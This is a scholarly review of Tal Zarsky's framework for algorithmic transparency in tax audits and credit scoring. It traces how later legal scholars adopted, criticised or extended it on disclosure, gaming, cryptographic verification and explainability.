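# Tal Zarsky's framework for algorithmic transparency: how scholars have used and criticised it

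## What Zarsky proposed in 2013 and 2016

Algorithmic transparency is the disclosure of how a computer system arrives at predictions or decisions about people. Demand for it grew as governments and companies began using predictive modelling, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to estimate what a person is like or will do. For example, a tax agency can work out what the returns of people it caught underpaying have in common, then audit new returns that resemble them. An audited taxpayer normally cannot find out why the agency chose their return.

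Tal Zarsky is a law professor at the University of Haifa who writes on data mining, privacy and discrimination. Scholars of algorithmic accountability often cite two of his articles. *Transparent Predictions* (2013) covers what to disclose about automated predictions, to whom and why. *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016) sorts the objections to algorithmic decisions into a small grid.

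The 2013 article deals with predictions by the US government, mainly in federal income tax collection and law enforcement. Zarsky had already used the tax case in a 2012 column for the magazine Communications of the ACM, where he wrote that the government receives more than 100 million returns a year and uses computers to pick out the very few that it audits. In his account, governments use prediction when they hold personal information and the conduct they want to stop is hard and expensive to detect, as tax evasion is. He argued in the column that automated selection can shield minorities from the unconscious bias of human officials, though he granted that biased datasets may carry the same bias into the software. In the 2013 article he complained that people in politics, law and academia all called for transparency without making clear what it required, and that they had different and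 even competing reasons for wanting it.

### Three stages, and who gets to see them

Zarsky divides prediction into three stages: collecting data, analysing it to build a model, and using the model's output. The legal philosopher John Danaher explains these stages using the example of tax audits in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* (2014). He found Zarsky's article "a bit of sprawling mess" but thought its ideas worth extracting. Zarsky also wrote a shorter companion piece, *Transparency in data mining* (2013), as a chapter of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, which he edited with Bart Custers, Toon Calders and Bart Schermer. There he counts four segments, because he treats the feedback that comes in after an agency has used its model as a separate segment.

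At the collection stage, the agency decides which records to gather and how to match entries in different databases that seem to belong to the same person. It could publish a list of the databases and its rules for matching, though Zarsky notes in the chapter that clear rules may not exist, in which case a duty to disclose them would require the agency to write them. It could go further and give people access to the data.

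The analysis stage is more technical. The agency could name its software if it bought a commercial product, or release the source code if it had its own. But people also make policy choices at this stage that can be explained without code. They decide how many honest taxpayers the model may flag by mistake (false positives) and how many evaders it may miss (false negatives). They also decide whether a person must be able to understand why the model flags a return, or whether a correlation is enough.

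Most public attention goes to the usage stage, which covers the factors that mark a return as suspicious, what auditors do with the result, and how often the model is right. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps its selection algorithms secret. In *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the tax scholar Jacob Goldin compares them to the recipe for Coca-Cola. Information about a model's results often does not exist until someone produces it, so transparency at this stage can mean a duty to do research. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) did such research in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Neither they nor the IRS could observe taxpayers' race, so they estimated the difference in audit rates statistically. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7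 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though its selection did not use race.

At every stage someone must also decide who receives the information. An oversight body, such as an inspector or a panel of vetted experts, can see material that the agency withholds from everyone else. The affected person may care only about their own case, and the general public could get anything from a list of databases to the entire code. Danaher says that a wider audience makes a process more transparent, but that privacy or another important goal can favour a narrower one. The table applies the scheme to a tax agency. Its entries are examples of what the agency could disclose, not recommendations.

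| Stage | Oversight body | Taxpayer under audit | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Databases used and rules for matching records | The records held on that taxpayer | Names of the databases |
| Analysing data | Source code and test results | How the model treats a return like theirs | Error rates the agency accepts |
| Using the output | All factors that trigger audits; audit results by group | Factors that triggered this audit | Share of audits that found nothing wrong |

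### Four reasons to disclose

Zarsky gives four rationales for transparency: efficient and fair government, crowdsourcing, privacy, and autonomy. Each requires a different part of the process to be open, which is why he divides the process into stages.

The argument from efficient and fair government is that officials do better work when others can see it. Zarsky separates transparency from accountability, the obligation of officials to answer for what they do, because an internal review might secure accountability without telling the public anything. He therefore has to explain how telling the public would improve officials' work. He suggests two mechanisms, shame and pressure from markets or voters, which he takes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's reading of Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice who championed publicity as a check on power.

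In the chapter, Zarsky argues that shame works only under certain conditions. The public must take an interest, or at least a few experts must, who then alert everybody else. The official responsible must be identifiable and must care. The conduct must also break a norm that people already hold. For a tax agency, these conditions favour openness about data collection, since taxpayers will readily object if they learn that the agency is searching their medical records, for example. The case for disclosing the analysis is weaker, because the decisions are technical and junior analysts make many of them. The case is mixed at the usage stage, because evidence of discrimination would cause an uproar but society has no settled view of how many false positives are too many. Danaher adds that officials who fear the public may yield to popular prejudice and end up with a less fair model.

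Crowdsourcing relies on the hope that outsiders, who together have more expertise and time than any agency, will find the model's errors and suggest improvements. It depends most on making the analysis stage open, because the gap between the agency's knowledge and outsiders' knowledge is widest there. Zarsky expects enough people to volunteer, some out of altruism and others as a hobby or for academic research.

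In the second part of his series, Danaher accepts that the expertise exists but objects that the argument works only if the crowd shares the agency's goal. Many people do not want to pay their taxes, and some of them have the skill to sabotage the model. Others could use what they learn to escape an audit, although volunteers who support the goal might catch the saboteurs. Zarsky's remedy is to disclose only to trusted experts. Danaher finds this "pretty banal" because agencies already do it. The case of Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency, suggests that it does not always work.

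The Snowden case is more relevant to secrecy than to sabotage, because a vetted expert who leaks has not corrupted the model, and the agency may still have benefited from the advice. The objection about goals is stronger, because answering it means giving up the crowd, which was most of what distinguished crowdsourcing from hiring consultants. Danaher also complains that Zarsky hardly separates this rationale from the previous one, since both seem to aim at better outcomes. He keeps them distinct by reading the argument from fair government as being about bias and the argument from crowdsourcing as being about society's overall well-being.

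The privacy rationale is that people should control information about themselves, so the agency should notify taxpayers whose records it mines. This mostly concerns the collection of data. Zarsky thinks it applies to the analysis only to the extent that people have a right to know what their data will be used for. The audience is still wide, because almost everyone's data goes into such systems. Danaher considers the argument fatally flawed as it stands, because notice doesn't protect anyone's privacy without a right to say "stop". Zarsky does not rely on it heavily either. He observes that people easily give up control of their data in commercial life, and he is reluctant to overrule them.

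The autonomy argument is that a person the agency singles out has a claim to know why. Zarsky connects this claim with due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A list of the databases is not enough, since knowing that the agency holds one's bank records does not explain the audit. The agency has to open the usage stage, and probably the analysis stage too, because a taxpayer who receives only a string of parameters may still find the choice arbitrary. In principle, the agency owes this explanation only to the people it audits. But Zarsky argues that they will post what they learn online, that the pieces will add up to a partial and often wrong picture, and that the agency would do better to tell everyone from the start.

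### Two arguments against

One argument for secrecy is that disclosure defeats the policy by letting people game its predictions. Gaming means changing one's behaviour to alter a prediction without changing what the prediction is about. An evader, for example, may keep evading while no longer looking like an evader. In a companion post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher follows Zarsky's argument through the stages. A list of databases is of little use to an evader if the databases are vast, and source code helps only the few who can read it. The real danger is in revealing the proxies, the measurable traits that a model uses in place of something that cannot be observed directly.

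The effect of publishing a proxy depends on what the proxy is. If it is another illegal act, publication may discourage that act, but serious offenders will also learn to avoid it to escape detection. Publishing an innocent proxy is more problematic. If charitable giving predicts tax evasion, evaders will stop giving once they know, and honest people who fear an audit may stop too. If the proxy is a trait that nobody can change, nobody can game it. Later users of the scheme dispute how much gaming threatens systems in practice.

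Unchangeable traits do raise the other problem, stigma. Suppose the agency announces that people of a certain description are more likely to understate their income. Zarsky assumes that people handle complex statistical inferences badly and fall back on crude rules of thumb. He describes two mistakes they are likely to make. They may forget that the finding holds in only one domain. In Zarsky's example, people who are told that law professors who write about transparency tend to evade tax conclude that such professors are prone to crime in general. They may also treat a correlation across a group as a fact about each member's character. If New Yorkers evade tax at a somewhat higher rate, for example, people may take that as a reason to think a neighbour from New York is dishonest.

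The victims can include members of groups that have not suffered prejudice before. Danaher imagines an algorithm that links tax evasion with hipsters, or terrorism with surnames ending in "y". A newly invented category of suspects has few organisations to defend it, so its members could be worse placed than a minority with long experience of fighting discrimination. In the companion chapter, Zarsky adds that a causal explanation would deepen the stigma. For example, saying that people evade tax because of how they live is more stigmatising than saying only that they evade it more often.

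Zarsky's own reply is to teach the public what can and can't be concluded from a statistical inference, and to warn people about their biases. Danaher prefers this to secrecy in principle, but suspects that governments will balk at the cost and find it easier to keep decision processes opaque, meaning that outsiders cannot see them or cannot understand them. That seems right, and education would also have to work rather well, since educated people make these mistakes too.

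Another reply follows from Zarsky's discussion of leaks. Even if an agency keeps its methods secret, people who hear partial accounts from those under audit may wrongly conclude that it targets a race or religion. He argues that a government that does not do this has an interest in showing its methods.

Distinguishing between stages and recipients is probably the best answer to the stigma argument. Stigma arises when the general public learns the proxies, which is no reason to hide them from an oversight body and hardly any reason to hide the list of databases or the error rates from anyone. Secrecy also doesn't spare a group the treatment itself, as the audit rates that Elzayn and colleagues found under a secret algorithm show. The remaining argument is against publishing the profile to the general public, which is much narrower than an argument against transparency.

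### The policy blueprint

In Part VI of *Transparent Predictions*, Zarsky moves from these arguments to a policy framework. In the companion chapter, he also sets out a segment-by-segment blueprint concrete enough to apply to the tax agency. The blueprint makes openness the default because it concerns a democratic government.

For collection, the agency would publish the list of datasets but not their contents, which only the person concerned could see. It would not disclose its techniques for merging records to the public, but internal auditors would check them with help from selected experts. For analysis, Zarsky wants considerably more disclosure than governments now offer. Selected experts would receive the software, which they could not share commercially, but they could tell the public if they found a hidden agenda in the code. The agency would also tell the public what level of error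 it accepts.

Zarsky concedes that all the arguments for disclosing the patterns that single people out are strong, except crowdsourcing, but he still recommends keeping the patterns secret. He argues that publishing them would let people circumvent the system, and that a demand for publication "has no chance – and probably with good reason". Instead, he asks that officials at least be able to understand the patterns they use, even if this makes the process somewhat less efficient. He would not require them to have a causal theory, because that would slow the work and feed stigma, and because people can imagine a cause for nearly anything. For feedback, he wants the government to study its errors and the effects on minorities, and to disclose what it finds.

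Zarsky's blueprint offers little to the taxpayer under audit, because it does not reveal why that return was selected and not another. Yet autonomy was the rationale that most required transparency at the usage stage. Zarsky offers the consolation that people will at least know that someone is looking into the matter. He presents the blueprint as general guidance, to be adjusted case by case for cost, technical difficulty and the strength of the arguments for opacity.

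### The 2016 grid

In 2016, Zarsky asked the broader question of what, if anything, is wrong with algorithmic decisions. *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* reduces the debate to two dimensions: the problems people complain of, which concern efficiency or fairness, and the attributes of algorithms that make those problems worse, which are automation and opacity. His example is credit scoring, in which a lender uses a formula, often the proprietary FICO score in the United States, to estimate whether a customer will repay.

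Efficiency objections are that the systems may be inaccurate, because the data may be wrong or human behaviour may be too hard to predict. According to Danaher's later post for the IEET, Zarsky finds these objections relatively weak. He argues that errors in individual records can cancel out in the aggregate, and that the fair comparison is with the bank clerk the formula replaced, who may have done worse. He still wants research on how accurate the systems are.

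The fairness concerns take up more room. Zarsky lists three:

- **Unfair transfers of wealth**, where wealth includes opportunities. They can run from consumers to firms, as when a bank uses scores to design a product that looks attractive to a struggling customer but favours the bank; from some consumers to others, as when rich people pay advisers to work the system; or away from groups that discrimination law protects.
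- **Arbitrariness.** Of two people who seem identical, one gets credit and the other does not, and nobody can say why. The system may be accurate overall and still do this.
- **Harm to autonomy**, when a firm uses data without informed consent or leaves people no meaningful part in a decision about them.

Danaher draws these objections as a tree, with efficiency and fairness as the main branches, and asks how automation and opacity contribute to each one. Putting one objection in each cell of a grid takes some interpretation, because most of them involve both automation and opacity.

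| | Automation | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | The formula treats a customer's questions about a mortgage as a sign of risk, and no loan officer is there to see that they show prudence | A wrong entry lowers a score, and the customer cannot tell that it mattered |
| **Fairness** | The applicant has no human being to argue with before the refusal | A formula disadvantages a protected group, and outsiders cannot detect it |

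Transparency plays a smaller part here than in 2013. It can help people correct their data, but Zarsky points out that many never use their existing right to check their credit records. It might even help the wealthy most, since they can pay someone to study whatever the lender discloses. For protected groups, the remedy depends on the source of the harm. If the formula uses race explicitly, the law should forbid it. If the designers' bias has influenced the formula, someone needs to scrutinise the code. If the formula has an unequal effect that nobody can explain, as with the tax audits, disclosure has to be combined with empirical study.

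Zarsky also repeats the argument of his 2012 column that automating a decision can remove human prejudice from it, which would weaken the position of those who now benefit from that prejudice. He finds the objection from autonomy hardest to answer. Procedural rights and disclosure would reduce the harm to autonomy, but he thinks some harm is unavoidable once an institution hands a decision to a complex algorithm. He claims only that efficiency and fairness cover the main complaints, not every possible one.

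## How Citron, Pasquale and de Laat used and amended the scheme

A scholar can cite Zarsky without using his framework. Some cite him for a fact that another source could have supported equally well, such as that lenders keep their formulas secret. Others adopt one of his distinctions, for example by deciding separately what an agency should tell an inspector and what it should tell the public. Still others reach a similar view independently, from their own earlier work or from a different problem. Citation counts do not distinguish a borrowed fact from a borrowed distinction, and they omit anyone who reached the same view without reading him. Reading the sentences that cite him is a better way to judge his influence.

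### Seven footnotes on credit scoring

The law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) cite *Transparent Predictions* in seven footnotes of *The Scored Society*. They write about private firms that score people, mainly credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and sell reports and scores to lenders. They criticise credit scores as opaque, arbitrary and harder on women and minorities. They cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus, on a scale from 300 to 850. Some of that difference may be due to the bureaus holding different records about the same person, but outsiders cannot tell because the formulas are trade secrets.

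Four of the seven footnotes support facts. One supports the statement that scoring companies refuse to reveal their methods, two support a description of how software engineers build a model, and one accompanies a remark about the datasets that a regulator's technicians would need to see. Citron and Pasquale conclude from the description of the engineers' work that programmers' biases enter a system at every step, but for this they cite Citron's own *Technological Due Process* (2008), not Zarsky. In a fifth footnote, they cite Zarsky and another of Citron's articles to support a proposal that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, should assess how scoring systems affect privacy and protected groups.

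Citron and Pasquale go further in the text accompanying the last two footnotes, where they name Zarsky and accept his argument that telling the public what kinds of data a system uses carries little social risk, except where the government's datasets are secret. This argument depends on his separating data collection from the later stages. They also extend it from government to business, which raises a problem that a tax agency does not have. Some data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, refuse to name their sources, citing confidentiality agreements. Citron and Pasquale reply that the law would not accept this excuse from a credit bureau and should not accept it from a broker.

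They have a division of their own that resembles Zarsky's stages, but they give no citation for it. They split scoring into gathering data, calculating scores, passing the scores to decision-makers and using them, and they attach different rights to each step:

- **Gathering.** People could inspect and correct their data and learn where it came from, once a firm holds data on more than 2,000 individuals.
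- **Calculating.** The calculations would ideally be public, with closed review where a trade secret deserves protection.
- **Passing on.** The firm would notify people when it sends their scores to someone else.
- **Using.** Scoring systems would need a licence and regular audits in critical settings such as employment, insurance and health care.

The extra step reflects the business Citron and Pasquale studied. A tax agency acts on its own predictions, while a credit bureau sells its scores to others. Citron and Pasquale had read Zarsky's article, which may have suggested the division to them, but anyone who follows the data through a scoring company would probably arrive at something similar. They use the division to ask which rights people should have at each stage, whereas Zarsky asks which reasons for transparency apply there.

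Citron and Pasquale had both worked on these problems before Zarsky's article. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron examined the automated systems that administer public benefits. Some had cut off people's benefits without explanation, largely because the developers had left out audit trails, the records of the facts and rules behind each decision. She called for audit trails that nobody can alter. Pasquale argued for "qualified transparency" in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, a 2010 article on internet companies. Citron and Pasquale cite that article and a 2001 article on copyright by Dan Burk and Julie Cohen for the idea of disclosing a scoring system only to trusted neutral experts. Zarsky's proposal to let selected experts see the software therefore had precedents, and Citron and Pasquale were continuing their own work when they recommended expert review.

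Citron and Pasquale disagree with Zarsky, whose blueprint offers the affected person very little. They would ideally open the logic of scoring systems to everyone, and they insist that people at least receive notice and a chance to challenge a score. They also suggest software that lets consumers try out decisions in advance. Suppose a woman has a bill 30 days overdue. She could pay it now with an expensive payday loan or in 40 days by working overtime. If she knew whether the delay would lower her score by 100 points or five, she could choose sensibly. A bureau cannot promise what its formula will do next year, but it could run her case through old versions. It could help her this way without publishing the formula, although a person who tried enough combinations could work out much of it.

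In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Pasquale turned to a wider imbalance in who can watch whom. He argued that people's loss of privacy might be worthwhile if companies and governments became comparably open, but that they mostly have not. This argument does not depend on Zarsky's stages.

### De Laat's objection to matching reasons with stages

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) adopts both the stages and the recipients from Zarsky's scheme. He credits Zarsky for both, though for the recipients he also points to a table in Pasquale's book. He concludes that anyone who calls for transparency must specify what to disclose and to whom.

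De Laat does not adopt Zarsky's list of rationales. He considers fair government, privacy and a person's right to reasons all forms of accountability, and sees no gain in separating them beforehand. He calls relating each rationale to particular stages "a futile exercise", because the stages of machine learning depend on one another. Explaining what a profile means requires explaining how the developers built it, which in turn requires describing the data.

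One of his examples is a model for university admissions. Suppose the developers train it on past applicants whom staff labelled "fit" or "unfit", and prejudiced staff labelled some capable women unfit. The model will learn to reject similar women. An inspector who sees only how the university uses the model will find that it admits fewer women, but not why. An inspector who sees only the records of past applicants might find the wrong labels, but not whether the developers corrected for them. De Laat says developers can do this by relabelling borderline cases, changing the mix of examples, adding constraints against discrimination or adjusting the finished rules. An inspector who sees only the software may find nothing wrong with it, since it correctly learned the patterns in the data.

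De Laat is right about this inspector, who needs all three stages to find the cause and assign responsibility. But other purposes require less disclosure. An applicant who suspects that the university recorded her exam mark wrongly needs to see only her own record. A newspaper that wants to know whether the model admits fewer women needs only the results, just as researchers could estimate racial differences in tax audits without seeing the IRS's algorithm. Matching purposes with stages still helps to work out the least an institution must disclose for each purpose. Zarsky also allowed for some dependence between stages, since he thought a taxpayer who wants reasons would probably need to see the analysis as well as the use of its output.

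De Laat starts from the position that everyone should see everything, then considers the objections. One is that the training data would leak and be used for other purposes, so he would show whole datasets only to oversight bodies and let individuals inspect their own entries. Publishing the model could invite gaming or stigma, so he would keep the model from the public too. Companies will defend their trade secrets, but he thinks they might accept closed inspection as a compromise. The last objection is inscrutability, meaning that a model can remain opaque even after full disclosure, so he prefers models that people can understand.

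De Laat concludes that normally only oversight bodies should see everything, while affected individuals should receive a full explanation of the decisions about them. Apart from that explanation, his conclusion is close to Zarsky's blueprint. He also needs the stages to reach it, because he withholds the data for one reason and the model for others. He presents the conclusion as provisional and would let the public see more once models are hard to manipulate and easy to understand. He also recognises that suitable oversight bodies may not exist. Where there are none, his recommendation would keep the model secret from everyone outside the institution.

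### Whether disclosure invites gaming

The main dispute is about gaming, because fear of it is a large part of the case for denying the public access. De Laat explains the problem by comparing predictions with hotel rankings. If a review site announces that cleanliness counts, hotels will clean their rooms and guests will benefit. But people who know which proxies a predictive model uses can change those and otherwise behave as before.

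Drawing on the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, Zarsky also argued that if taxpayers know which group the IRS concentrates on, people outside that group will cheat more, because they know they can do so undetected. Cofone and Strandburg quote the passage in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019). This is not strictly gaming, because these taxpayers change the conduct the agency is trying to predict and leave the proxies alone. Showing that the proxies are hard to fake would therefore not answer the argument, though auditing some returns at random might.

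Citron and Pasquale think that companies exaggerate the danger of gaming. They accept that it is a real problem for search engines, since a website owner can create pages full of links to push a site up the rankings. But they argue that the signals in a credit score are far more expensive to fake. They later concede that some of these signals would lose their value if everybody knew about them. If people learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, those most desperate for a loan might be the first to open or close accounts until they had four.

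These two statements are compatible because some signals, such as years of bills paid on time, are hard to fake, while others, such as the number of accounts, are easy to change. That supports withholding some details of a formula, but fewer than companies ask to withhold. Citron and Pasquale put the burden of proof on the companies. They would let a scoring company keep its logic from the public if it can show that publicity does harm, but not from the FTC or from independent experts sworn to secrecy.

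Zarsky returned to the question with the law professor Jane Bambauer in *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky 2018). They write that decision-makers want to know some "key characteristic" of a person, such as future ability to repay, but can only estimate it from proxies. People game an algorithm when they deliberately exploit the gap between the characteristic and the proxies. For example, if a health programme tracks exercise and food purchases, somebody games it by strapping the fitness tracker to the dog and buying carrots without eating them, but not by taking up running and eating better.

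They describe four tactics. A smuggler who takes a road without checkpoints practises avoidance. The person with the uneaten carrots alters conduct, and a taxpayer who reports a false income alters an input. Obfuscation means flooding a system with misleading information, often as a protest. When rumours spread that police were using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock, more than a million users marked themselves as present there, which made the check-ins useless for identifying protesters.

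Bambauer and Zarsky treat gaming as morally neutral and very common. One of their examples is a direct challenge to Citron and Pasquale. People who hope to buy a home start using credit cards and paying them off because lenders will look at the record, not because this makes them more responsible. This is a good example of a signal that people produce on purpose, but it is less clear that they mislead anybody, since someone who pays every bill for a year has given the lender some real evidence of being able to pay.

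The article also treats secrecy, Zarsky's main answer to gaming in the 2013 blueprint, as one countermove among several. A designer can also collect more data, make the model more complex, add randomness, change the model often or rely on traits that people cannot easily alter. Zarsky's earlier work helps to identify the drawbacks of these measures. Collecting more data reduces privacy, a complex model is harder to explain, and relying on hard-to-change traits risks the stigma he warned about in 2013.

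Bambauer and Zarsky judge moves and countermoves by their effects on autonomy, accuracy, efficiency and the distribution of benefits. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but it usually makes the estimates less accurate and takes effort on both sides. Richer and better-educated people are generally better at it, and when poorer people do it, others are more likely to call it cheating. Bambauer and Zarsky deliberately do not rank these values and make only modest policy recommendations, so they do not settle how much an agency should disclose.

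Cofone and Strandburg argue more firmly that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Gaming requires a proxy that is loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about and that people can change. They must also understand how the model combines it with other features. Machine-learning models often use many features in complicated ways, so changing one may achieve little, and changing the right combination can be difficult and expensive. They acknowledge, however, that one gameable algorithm may replace many human decision-makers, and that it cannot detect, as an interviewer might, that every applicant has started wearing a suit.

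Cofone and Strandburg use a hypothetical parole algorithm to show what an authority can disclose safely. The algorithm turns records, such as a list of past arrests, into features that it uses to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested again. The parole authority then treats a new arrest as a stand-in for what it wants to know, which is whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime. Prisoners might change a feature by improving their behaviour in prison, but they can't change the authority's decision to predict arrests, so Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the authority should generally disclose that decision and let people debate it. A tax agency could likewise disclose whether its model is designed to find the returns most likely to be wrong or those with the most money to recover.

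Cofone and Strandburg also point out that a strategic response to disclosure can be good for society. It may make a person more deserving of a favourable decision, or it may correct the algorithm's mistake about someone who already deserved one. Such a correction can still harm someone else. If donations to charity attract audits, an honest taxpayer might stop donating to avoid a mistaken audit. The agency's selection then becomes more accurate, but the charity loses the money.

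Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of example. Zarsky's main example in 2013 was the tax audit, while Citron and Pasquale's was the credit score.

| | Tax audit | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model estimates** | Whether a return understates the tax due | Whether a borrower will repay |
| **Who supplies the data** | To a large extent, the taxpayer | Mostly lenders and other businesses |
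| **What the person can see** | Neither the score nor the formula | The score, the credit history and a few key factors |
| **A cheap way to game it** | Leave out a deduction that attracts audits | Open or close an account |
| **A change that makes the person a better case** | Report the missing income | Build lasting habits of paying on time |

Disclosure is riskier for tax audits than for credit scoring. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can seldom falsify the data an algorithm uses, because somebody else collects and records it. That fits credit scoring fairly well, but taxpayers fill in their own returns. An evader who knew which entries raise suspicion could change them in minutes, giving up only a deduction or two. US judges have accepted that even telling taxpayers their audit scores could help them avoid an audit.

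Credit scoring, by contrast, already works with partial disclosure. Citron and Pasquale note that FICO announces how much weight it gives to broad categories of information, that US law entitles people to buy their scores, and that Amazon sells dozens of books on how to improve them. Lenders still use the scores. This is some evidence that disclosing the categories does not make the scores useless for prediction, although it cannot show what would happen if FICO published the whole formula. Zarsky's case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the detailed patterns behind tax audits than for credit scoring in general.

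De Laat's compromise is also weak here. He would give individuals a report on the decisions made about them, and expects this to help people who later try to game the system only a little. But Zarsky had predicted that people would post such information online and piece it together. If Zarsky is right, a tax agency that explains every audit will gradually reveal many of its proxies, unless it keeps changing the model.

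Complexity might prevent this, as Cofone and Strandburg suggest, but it would also make the reports less useful. If a model combines so many features that an evader cannot work out what to change, an honest taxpayer who reads the explanation will probably not understand why the agency chose their return.

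## Whether disclosure can verify or explain a decision

Even if a tax agency gave an audited taxpayer its source code and every factor it uses, she could not tell whether the agency had applied that code to her return, and she might not understand the code. A mathematical proof that the agency followed its code could address the first problem and a clear explanation of the code could address the second, but neither would address both.

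### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues deal mainly with the first complaint. They want institutions to be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that an institution applied the same announced rule in every case. They object to what they regard as the dominant view among legal scholars, that transparency will make automated decisions accountable. They cite Citron and Pasquale as arguing that scoring systems must be transparent, but do not cite Zarsky, although tax audits are among their main examples.

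They give four reasons why disclosure is not enough. One is that institutions often have good grounds for secrecy, such as preventing people from gaming the system, or protecting trade secrets or the privacy of the people in the data.

People who inspect code can also miss flaws. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Running a program on test cases shows only how it treats those cases, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. Mathematicians have proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Programmers can often guarantee that a particular program has a property, but they have to design the program with that in mind.

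Randomness also makes decisions hard to verify. If the agency picks some tax returns by chance, any selection is consistent with its code, so an official could rerun the program until it picked a personal enemy's. Many systems also change over time. Some models update after every decision, so the version an agency discloses is out of date before anyone can analyse it.

Kroll and colleagues propose that an institution should prove that it followed its rule, even if it keeps the rule secret. The simpler of the two cryptographic tools they use is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. An agency puts a file, such as its audit formula, through a calculation that produces a short string of characters and an opening key. It publishes the string and keeps the file and the key. Nobody can work out the contents of the file from the string, and the agency cannot later find a different file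 that fits it. If a court orders the agency to hand over the file and the key, the court can check that the file is the one the agency committed to.

The agency could still cheat by sealing a meaningless file or refusing to open the envelope. The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, prevents this. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agency publishes separate commitments to the formula *P*, the data *x* on one return, and the decision *y*, then proves that *P* applied to *x* gives *y*. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the formula, the return or the decision.

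If the agency committed to its formula before the audited taxpayer filed, and used the same commitment for every return, she could be sure that no official had changed the formula after seeing hers. She would still not know whether it was designed from the start to single her out. Kroll and colleagues point out that extra weight for a combination of one postal code, gender and month of birth could be enough to do this. To rule that out, an inspector would have to read the formula, or the agency would have to prove that it contains no such combination.

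### The visa lottery

Their worked example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. A computer puts the applicants in each group into random order, and the department takes as many from the top as a legal formula allows. Some applicants suspect that the department favours people who have helped the US government, and this suspicion can expose winners to reprisals. The department made matters worse in the 2012 lottery, when programming errors led it to announce incorrect results.

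Publishing everything would not settle these doubts. The software takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran it would get a different order. Publishing the entries would also expose people who do not want others to know that they applied. The department could publish numbers instead of names, but then an official could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

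Kroll and colleagues would redesign the lottery in these steps:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software.
2. It publishes a commitment to the data in all the applications.
3. The department and outsiders jointly produce a seed, a short random value from which the software calculates the entire order. The department fixes its own contribution in advance. The rest can come from a public ceremony, independent organisations or the applicants, so that nobody controls the result.
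4. The software runs. Because the order now depends only on the seed and the applications, an auditor who has both can reproduce it.
5. The department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and data produce exactly this result.
6. An oversight body reads the software to check that it does what the law requires.

They acknowledge that, under this design, an official could still add fake applications and give any visas these won to people of the official's choice. Ruling this out requires further techniques, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

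They also concede that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. An agency that applies a prejudiced rule to everybody passes the test. The agency could prove more, for example that its formula never uses race, or that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. But somebody must first decide which properties matter. Ignoring race is a weak guarantee, as the IRS audits show. With machine learning the choice is harder to avoid, because the computer derives the rule from data and no official writes it down.

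The proposal in *Accountable Algorithms* would strengthen Zarsky's blueprint more than undermine it. The experts he wanted to inspect the software could read every line and still not know whether the agency had used that version on a particular tax return. Cryptographic commitments and proofs would let them check, while the agency kept secret the patterns Zarsky thought it should hide. The paper is also a little unfair to legal scholars, because Citron and Pasquale asked for audits, notice and a chance to challenge scores as well as disclosure.

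### Rules that nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

The taxpayer's other complaint is that she does not understand the decision. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two difficulties that other writers tend to treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for people to follow, a problem de Laat also raised. It is nonintuitive if people can see which statistical relationship it relies on but cannot make sense of that relationship.

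Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can work out mentally what the model will do with a given input. Four mathematical properties make this easier:

- **Linearity:** each further unit of an input changes the output by the same amount.
- **Monotonicity:** raising an input always moves the output in the same direction, if it moves at all.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in an input never makes the output jump.
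- **Low dimensionality:** the model uses few variables.

They take an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a credit-scoring system that lacked all four. An applicant who had lived at the same address for less than six months received 39 points. This fell to 30 after six months and 27 after a year and a half, and stayed below 39 until at least seven and a half years.

An applicant with enough patience could follow this part of the system and still wonder why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who had stayed for three years. Simplifying the rule would not answer that question. The law professor Pauline Kim discusses a finding that simplification would not explain either, that employees who installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive of the company involved suggested that such people make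 informed choices. That may be right, but people can invent a story like this for almost any correlation.

Selbst and Barocas cite Zarsky for minor points, and none of the citations concerns his stages, recipients or rationales. They use his two articles as examples of how writers describe algorithms as "opaque" and ask for them to be "transparent". They also list the 2016 article among works that treat opacity as the opposite of transparency, a usage they think obscures the differences between problems. Their other citations are to an earlier article of his on secrecy in government data mining and to his article with Bambauer on gaming.

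### What people want from an explanation

Selbst and Barocas find three reasons for wanting explanations. The first is the belief that respect for a person's dignity and autonomy requires them, which is close to Zarsky's autonomy rationale. The second is to help people get a better result next time, and the third is to find out whether the basis of a decision is justified. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI serves the third purpose.

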